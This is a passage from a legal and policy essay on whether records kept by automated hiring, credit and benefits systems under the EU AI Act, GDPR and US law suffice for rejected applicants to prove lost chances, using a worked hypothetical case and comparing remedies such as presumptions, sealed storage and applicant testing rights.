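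*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, and usually omit how people used the system and whether they really exercised oversight. In Ana's case, such a log could show that a recruiter pressed "reject" but not whether the recruiter had opened her CV.

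### Group data under the AI Act

The same 2026 regulation makes some group data easier to hold but harder to use as evidence. Providers, and now also the organisations that use the systems, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but this provision does not require them to. They may not pass the data to others, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

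An employer that finds and fixes a racial bias in its tool would then have to delete the data that shows whom the bias affected, and an applicant's expert might not be able to see that data even before it is deleted. A court order might override the restriction, but the regulation does not set out a procedure for one. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so the restriction would not stop Ana's employer from keeping a record of applicants' sex for a discrimination claim.

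National authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the regulator responsible for an AI system for any documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, and the regulator must get it from the provider or user if necessary. This gives them access to existing records but does not require anyone to keep records longer. The EU's AI Office can order a company to retain data, but its exclusive powers mainly cover systems built by the same company or group as the underlying general-purpose model. A hiring tool built on another company's model would normally fall to national authorities.

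### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives individuals more access to information than the AI Act does. A person can ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If software alone made a significant decision about them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. But the information that the company later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A Vienna court asked an expert what she would need to check the result. The judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, gives the expert's list:

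- the personal data that went into the score
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- the scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers

This is close to the first half of the table for Ana, and the last item is a sample of the pool.

In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the EU, gave CK less than that. It held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how. Sending only a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such a counterfactual explanation would not give Ana a percentage.

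The ruling also lets Ana get the personal data that the company generated about her, which should include the misread date and her score. If a company objects that some material is a trade secret or would infringe other people's privacy, it must give that material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An expert working for the court might therefore see the whole pool even if Ana doesn't.

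The right of access doesn't help if the company has already deleted the data. Under the GDPR, organisations must not keep personal data longer than they need it, and many employers delete rejected applicants' files within months. A request on the day of the rejection could have saved Ana's data, but she had no reason to suspect a misread date.

The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human made the final decision, which could help applicants whom the GDPR rule misses. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, points out that the right matters only where the GDPR gives no similar right. The article was not postponed, but the high-risk classification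 it depends on was, so in practice it should start to help applicants in December 2027.

A separate proposal to amend the GDPR could weaken these rights. The law firm Arthur Cox's *GDPR and ePrivacy* explains that organisations could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Organisations could readily use that rule against a claimant looking for evidence. By contrast, the Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a dental patient was entitled to a free copy of their records even though they wanted them in order to sue the dentist.

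EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination. An official opinion on the proposal, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, would allow refusal only where the person intends abuse, not merely because they have a purpose other than data protection. That version would leave Ana's request safe. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

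### The directive that would have filled the gap

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have tied record-keeping to compensation. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care. In some cases it would also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output.

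These presumptions would have helped Ana prove the fault and its effect on her rejection, but not her chance at the interview. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The EU's revised rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and provide for disclosure of evidence. But they compensate people for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so they don't cover a lost job.

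Applicants have to rely on older discrimination law, under which the employer must prove that there was no discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a national court could consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether discrimination seemed likely. An employer that has lawfully deleted its logs is in a better position than one that still has them and refuses to share them.

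### The American rules

American law generally gives rejected applicants weaker access rights but sets longer retention periods. A federal regulation that the EEOC enforces requires private employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for one year from the date of the record or the decision, whichever is later. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. These include the applications and test papers of other candidates for the same job, so the regulation covers part of the pool.

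The rule covers records that an employer makes or keeps. It does not require the employer to create a score log or save a copy of the model. If the vendor's software shows a ranking on screen and never stores it, the employer may have nothing to preserve.

Credit records last longer because federal rules on credit discrimination require lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice of their decision for 25 months. Lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, though, lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, so an expert testing a lender's model for discrimination has to guess each applicant's race or sex from names and addresses.

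California comes closest to requiring what Ana's expert would need. Since October 2025 its employment regulations have required employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. That includes the system's inputs and outputs, and data that developers used to build or customise it for a particular employer. The definition should cover Ana's application, her score and the other applicants' scores, and it probably covers the employer's prompt. It does not clearly cover the model itself, without which no one can re-run the decision.

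Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required organisations to assess the effects of their systems and keep those assessments for at least three years. In 2025, before the law had applied to anyone, the legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026. An impact assessment would not show how the tool scored Ana, because it describes the tool as a whole.

Private claimants in the United States usually get records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant files. If a company does not, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can also tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. An employer whose software deletes logs automatically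 will often escape that penalty.

### Do the records outlast the claims?

A retention period is useful only if it lasts longer than the time a person has to make a claim. The table compares the two.

| Rule | How long records last | How long a claimant has |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act logs, from December 2027 | At least 6 months | In Germany, 2 months from rejection to raise a discrimination claim, but normally at least 3 years for a data protection claim |
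| US federal hiring records | 1 year, or until the case ends once someone files a charge | 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state |
| US consumer credit records | 25 months | 5 years to sue |
| California employment records | 4 years | 3 years to complain to the state, then 1 year to sue after receiving permission |

The deadlines for German discrimination claims and American charges of hiring discrimination fall within the retention periods. But a German applicant whose CV the software misread could sue under data protection law two years later, when the logs may have been gone for 18 months. An American borrower could sue nearly three years after the lender was free to delete the file.

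Records may also be missing when a claim is against a vendor, because the federal duty to keep hiring records until a case ends falls on the employer named in the charge. Derek Mobley's charge named Workday, and the group in his case includes people who applied to other companies from September 2020. Under the federal rule alone, an employer that used Workday's software but was not charged could have deleted its September 2020 applications a year later. Judge Lin did not allow notice to the group until May 2025. Workday may hold much of the same data, but interview notes and final decisions may exist only in the employer's records.

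Records may have to last long after a claim is filed. Chicago's firefighter applicants waited 16 years between their exam and the final order, and the court still needed their scores. A retired model is the record most likely to be lost in that time, because the company hosting it may never have been a party to the case.

### What no law requires

None of these laws requires anyone to keep a working copy of the model that made a decision. They also don't require an employer to make random choices or to record the probability of any it does make. An employer that scores each application once has no duty to find out whether a second run would have given a different answer.

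The law protects other records only partly. Outside California, few rules clearly require an employer to keep every applicant's score with the cut-off that applied on the day. Federal hiring law requires employers to keep any interview results they have written down, but not to link them to the scores. The AI Act specifically requires a record of who checked the software's result only for biometric systems. No rule described here requires a record of what a recruiter looked at before agreeing with the software.

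For Ana, an employer that followed all the American federal rules could still hand over her CV, the other 499 applications and a list of the five people it hired. Those records would support the average chance of 1%, worth $360. They might let an expert estimate the 15% if the employer had also saved old scores. They would not support the 80%, because estimating it requires the model.

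## Should AI decision systems be built to keep those records?

If an employer kept only the records that American federal law requires, Ana would have evidence for an award of about $360, compared with about $2,510 if the records were complete. A legislature could close that gap by requiring employers and their software suppliers to keep the missing records.

### The company holds the evidence

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examined lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. It found that claimants had to show why they needed to see how a system worked, but couldn't show this without already seeing how it worked.

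Their clearest figures concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 cases where the two sides disputed access. In one of those 21, a California court reasoned that published descriptions of the method were enough. A New Jersey court did order disclosure, partly because the defence could point to a similar program whose code another court had already opened to inspection. That program left out some weak evidence, which overstated the likelihood of guilt, and nobody could have learned this from its documentation. Similarly, Ana could learn nothing about her date from a supplier's description of its CV parser.

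Companies also often reply, much as Workday does, that people made the decision and the software played a minor part. A record of what the recruiter looked at would help settle how much the software mattered.

Suppliers worry that a duty to keep evidence would expose their trade secrets. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. An expert who can query the system enough times, and has the logs and computing power to analyse the answers, may learn about as much as someone who has the model itself.

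### Does access to evidence win cases?

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and benefits. Among resolved cases, claimants won 101 of the 109 (93%) in which they had some evidence of how the system behaved, and one of the 11 in which they had none. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Claimants with evidence won 92% to 94% of the time regardless of the quality of the company's explanation. The four claimants who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

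These figures can't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart accepts that evidence may be easier to obtain in strong cases, and that lawyers turn away cases they can't prove. A single researcher coded every case, and another table in the paper lists 13 resolved cases without evidence instead of 11.

The coding rule is a bigger problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific claim, such as that the system penalised people over 50, and as having no access if their claim stayed vague. That comes close to sorting the cases by strength. At least three of the losses without access were claims against Uber or Lyft that failed because of arbitration agreements, so better evidence would not have changed the outcome. Six claimants who had full access to a platform's algorithm still lost because Section 230, an American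 law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

The data are little help in estimating how many more people would win if companies had to keep records. The better argument for requiring records is that without them nobody can tell a good claim from a bad one.

### What records are worth to the employer

Recording a decision when it happens costs very little. A CV, the text the software extracted from it and the tool's answer take up perhaps 200 kilobytes. An employer with 100,000 applications a year would collect 20 gigabytes, which costs about $5 a year to store at typical cloud prices. A large model can take up a terabyte or more, but its host needs only one copy for all its customers.

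Reconstruction years later is expensive and lets both sides change their arguments. In an appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, the judges noted that a board of education had opposed a group award by arguing that back pay was "highly individualized". Later in the same case, the board argued that individual calculations would be a "quagmire of hypothetical judgments". The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts held that scores from a new exam Boston gave in 2014 were not enough to disprove the police officers' losses.

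Good records also protect employers from paying too much. If the tool misread 30 dates in Ana's round, an employer with all 500 applications on file owes about $75,300. An employer that can't show how many people the fault affected might face 30 separate awards of $4,320, or $129,600, which is $54,300 more. Rerunning the tool might also show that Ana would have failed even with the right date, in which case she lost no chance of the post.

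Pan and Gastwirth expect that if courts used their method, employers would have a reason to keep fuller data, because job-related factors may explain a gap that looks like discrimination. They cite a case against Rolls-Royce in which a pay gap between men and women disappeared once the analysis accounted for their different jobs. Their own study was missing data because their promotion records stopped about four years before the court ordered a new calculation in 2007.

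The incentive they describe depends on who has to prove the loss. If Ana must prove it, an employer without records may pay nothing, and keeping records can only hurt the employer. Records help the employer once it has to disprove her loss, as American employers must after a finding of discrimination.

The records could also help before anyone sues. If the employer discovered the misread dates within a week, it could interview Ana while the posts were still open. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) calls for something similar, "counterfactual reparation", which includes durable records and second chances for people whose options an AI system has removed. An interview in the next round would take the employer about an hour and give Ana back roughly the chance she lost.

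### Records that someone else can use

A company can store a lot of data and still lack useful records. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its approach on English administrative law, under which judges mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. The paper divides an automated decision into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards. At each stage, the organisation asks who might later need an account of what happened and records what that person would need. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

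Ana's case shows why they look beyond the model. The fault might lie in the parser, the employer's choice of cut-off, or an instruction to recruiters to ignore low scores, and none of these would show up in a perfect copy of the model.

Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to others. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a format for records of single decisions. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't establish, work it out again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and tests them on the statements that online platforms must publish in the EU when they remove content. The official format covers four questions fully, two partly and four not at all. One of the four it leaves out is whether anyone could work out the decision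 again, which is what Ana's expert needs to do.

Software can check that a record is complete but not that it is true, and in Brandes's tests a false record passed every check. Brandes also relies on Zhao and colleagues' result that a record written only by the company under investigation can't prove that nothing is missing.

Work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, has reached similar conclusions about the EU's AI Act. The Act does not specify most of what a log must contain. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log could meet part of the duty to record and still be useless as evidence for a legal finding. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that keeping a log is a separate duty from making human oversight possible. A new duty would therefore have to specify what a log must contain, or companies could comply and still leave Ana without useful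 evidence.

### Objections to a duty

Keeping applicants' CVs for years exposes them to leaks and to uses they never agreed to, and most of them will never make a claim. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, both to protect privacy and because too much data can hide what matters. The privacy worry is realistic, since only 18% of the 100 people who work with algorithmic systems surveyed in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) said that reuse of the data was a concern for their organisation's record-keeping.

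*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes a ledger for people who help oversee AI systems. Where possible, the ledger stores a hash instead of raw content. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The ledger also uses pseudonyms and stores identity details separately. Keeping only a hash would work for Ana's own CV, since she has a copy and the hash would prove that it is the one she sent. But only the company has the software's version, and an expert must be able to read it, so the company would have to keep that version in full, with a deletion date soon after the last deadline for claims.

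An employer that records applicants' ethnicity or disability creates a new way to discriminate. The usual safeguard is to store such data separately, as the method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* does. That method can also run before a rejection goes out and send suspicious cases to a person. Whoever runs the audit still holds the data, so some risk remains. A basic record-keeping duty aimed at errors like Ana's could leave this data out.

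Companies may fear, with good reason, that records will be used against them in lawsuits. Cen and colleagues found that when courts did order disclosure, clear flaws in a system often led to settlements. A company that tests its own tool for bias also risks creating a document that proves the other side's case, so never testing might look safer.

A duty to record decisions could reduce the advantage employers gain by avoiding bias tests. If every employer has to keep its decision log, a claimant's expert can run the tests even if the employer didn't. The company's own analysis could stay confidential, as a judge ruled that Workday's bias tests could. A general duty would also remove the current disadvantage to careful companies, whose good records help claimants while careless rivals have none to hand over.

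Staff may still spoil the records. In the survey, 23 of the 100 respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing information in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 of them for the better. Logs written automatically by the software leave less room for evasion than notes written by recruiters.

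**Cost for small firms.** Stewart uses two existing schemes to estimate the cost of letting rejected people test a system. American companies spend $5 to $10 on each dispute over a credit file, and European ones spend €15 to €50 on each request for personal data. At the American rate, the employer would pay $2,250 to $4,500 if all 450 people whom the tool rejected in Ana's round made a request. If 4% did, roughly the rate at which American consumers dispute their credit files, it would pay $90 to $180. Neither scheme involves keeping old models, so the real cost could be higher. A small firm can't build any of this itself, but it rarely builds its own screening tool, and the supplier could add the log once for all its customers.

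A detailed log may lead a court to treat 12% as a measurement when it is an estimate. Pan and Gastwirth left out margins of error because they thought courts cared mainly about the expected loss. Records let an expert narrow the first stage of Ana's estimate quickly by re-running the tool a thousand times. The interview stage improves slowly, because halving its margin of error takes four times as many past interviewees. An expert should state the range along with the figure. But deleting the records would increase the uncertainty, since without the model her award could be anywhere from $540 to $5,400.

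The best evidence about rejected people comes from choosing a few of them by lottery and interviewing them, even though the employer expects to turn them down. In the example of the 2% lottery, 95% of those people would not be hired, but neither would 91% of the ordinary interviewees. If the lottery took places from the shortlist, nine of Ana's 50 interviewees would lose their chance to people with lower scores, so an employer should add interviews for the lottery instead.

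A lottery for loans is harder to defend, given how many of Monedo's randomly chosen borrowers fell behind on repayments. Lenders could limit the lottery to small loans for people just below the cut-off. Doctors accept random allocation in trials when they don't know which treatment is better, but a hospital could not justify improving its records by withholding a treatment known to work. A lottery makes no sense for benefits, because the rules already determine who qualifies. The agency could instead have a person check a random sample of refusals.

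### When the records are missing

A duty to keep records does little to help Ana if the company breaks it and pays a small fine to a regulator. Several approaches either enforce the duty or work without it.

| Approach | Who bears the cost | What happens when data are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the company | A company without records, but only if someone makes a claim | The court assumes the missing fact in the claimant's favour |
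| Flat payments | The company, and claimants who lost more than the flat sum | Nothing changes, provided somebody can tell whom the fault affected |
| Sealed storage | The company, through a storage fee | The third party can show what it received, but not what the company left out |
| Sampled logging | The company, at a fraction of the full cost | Claimants outside the sample rely on averages |
| Counterfactual interrogation rights | The company runs the test system, and applicants spend time using it | Under Stewart's proposal, a lost model version counts against the company |

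A presumption is attractive because it doesn't burden careful companies. Courts can already tell a jury to assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, but they use this power sparingly. The law firm Littler describes a case in which 11 Asian-American police officers sued the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey for discrimination. The employer had not told its staff to preserve evidence, and it admitted that some was lost. An appeals court still upheld the trial judge's refusal to give the jury that instruction, and said judges should decide case by case. Employers can't plan for case-by-case decisions, so a legislature would have to set the consequence in advance. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) proposes borrowing the shifting burden of proof from employment discrimination law, with heavier duties for riskier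 systems.

If the employer can't re-run its tool, the court could presume that Ana would have passed it. Before any adjustment for fixed places, that raises her award from $4,320 to $5,400. Presuming that she would have got the job would give her $36,000 for a chance worth a small fraction of that, and most judges would avoid such a harsh rule. But a mild presumption can reward an employer for losing records. Suppose the lost records would have shown that a strong candidate had a 40% chance of getting the job, worth $14,400. If the court presumes the 15% chance of a typical applicant who passed, the employer saves $9,000 by losing the file. The court should therefore presume a chance near the top of what similar applicants achieved, and apply a harsher presumption if the employer deleted the records deliberately.

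With sealed storage, a third party holds an encrypted copy of the evidence and opens it only when a court asks. This protects the evidence from the company and keeps the supplier's secrets from rivals. Stewart suggests such an arrangement for sensitive systems, such as those used in criminal investigations, but it would also suit hiring. A company could still leave out a record before depositing the rest, which is the problem Zhao and colleagues identified. Applicants could help catch this if each received a receipt containing the hash of their stored file. If Ana's receipt matched nothing in the store, the court would know that something was missing. However, a single store of millions of CVs would attract thieves.

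Sampled logging keeps complete records for only some applicants. If Ana's employer kept a random tenth of its 500 applications, hers would probably not be included. The sample would also give a poor estimate of how many dates the parser misread in one round. It would contain about three of the 30 misread dates, and three out of 50 is consistent with roughly 10 to 80 across the whole pool. Ana's chance would then lie between about 4% and 10%, worth $1,500 to $3,500. Over 20 rounds the sample would grow to 1,000 applications and give a good estimate of how often the parser fails. Sampling therefore suits a regulator or a group claim much better than one applicant.

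### Letting rejected people question the tool

Stewart's main proposal would let rejected people test the system themselves. Under these "counterfactual interrogation rights", the process would run as follows:

1. The company tells the applicant that software contributed to the decision.
2. Within 30 days, the applicant asks for access to a test copy of the version that made it.
3. The applicant submits up to 50 changed applications and sees the score, a confidence interval and the rank for each.
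4. If a change that should not matter moves the result far enough, the applicant can appeal, and the company must justify the difference.

Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 on a tool with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This doesn't prove age discrimination, but it gives the employer something specific to explain. The company would keep logs for three years, and if it no longer had the right model version, the presumption would favour her.

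This differs from the counterfactual explanations that companies write, because the applicant chooses what to test. It also avoids most of the privacy problem, since nobody needs to see another applicant's file. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few for anyone to copy the model or learn to cheat it. Companies might program the test copy to behave better than the real model, much as some carmakers cheated in emissions tests, so Stewart would have regulators run surprise checks.

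Random variation is a more serious weakness, because any change that turns a rejection into a pass would be grounds for appeal. Suppose a language model passes the same unchanged application one time in five. An applicant who tests ten irrelevant changes once each has an 89% chance of at least one pass. The rule would therefore have to require repeated runs.

Fifty queries would be enough for that if Ana knew what to test. She could run the wrong date 25 times and the right date 25 times. If the right date passed 20 times, the 95% interval for her true chance of passing would run from about 61% to 91%. That range is too wide to give a reliable percentage, but it shows that she would probably have passed. Ana doesn't know that the software misread her date, though, so her first request should be to see what it read. Stewart includes this kind of checking among the things that evidence makes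 possible.

Most people would need help to use such a right well. Trained testers usually carry out the equivalent tests for housing discrimination, and Stewart suggests public funding and a standard set of tests that runs on request. Even then, testing the tool wouldn't show how people like Ana fare at interview or how many others the fault affected, so the employer would still have to keep its scores and results.

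### Where each approach works best

The case for a full duty to keep records is strongest for benefits, whatever the size of the agency. The agency needs to keep only the facts it used, the rule it applied and the result, and it already holds most of these in order to make payments. With that record, a person wrongly refused benefits can prove the whole loss without estimating a lost chance.

Applicants for consumer credit don't compete with each other, so testing the lender's own model can largely establish what chance an applicant lost. Interrogation rights therefore suit consumer credit well, particularly at large lenders that use fixed scores and cut-offs. A lender that relies on a loan officer's judgment would need to record that judgment too.

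Large employers, and suppliers that screen for many employers, have the best reason to keep all their records, including interview results and the odds of any lottery. They handle enough applicants to produce useful rates, and one fault can affect thousands of people. A presumption against them would be a fair penalty because they can easily avoid it. Sealed storage makes most sense when a supplier serves hundreds of companies, since claimants would otherwise have to collect evidence from each one.

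The objections are strongest for a small employer. A bakery with one vacancy and 20 applicants will never have 200 similar interviewees, so even with perfect records it would have to guess the second half of the estimate. It should keep the applications and a note of whom it hired, while its supplier keeps the scores and the model. If the tool wrongly rejects someone, a modest flat payment or a guaranteed interview for the next vacancy would probably serve both sides better than a lawsuit over the applicant's exact chances. The same applies to a landlord with one flat, because the company that sold the tenant score has nearly all the evidence about that score.

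Hospitals lie somewhere in between. They already keep detailed notes about each patient, so adding the software's recommendation and the doctor's response takes little extra work. But outside a proper trial, they can't use a lottery to treat some patients they would otherwise refuse and see how they fare, so refused patients' chance of recovery is the least certain part of any claim.
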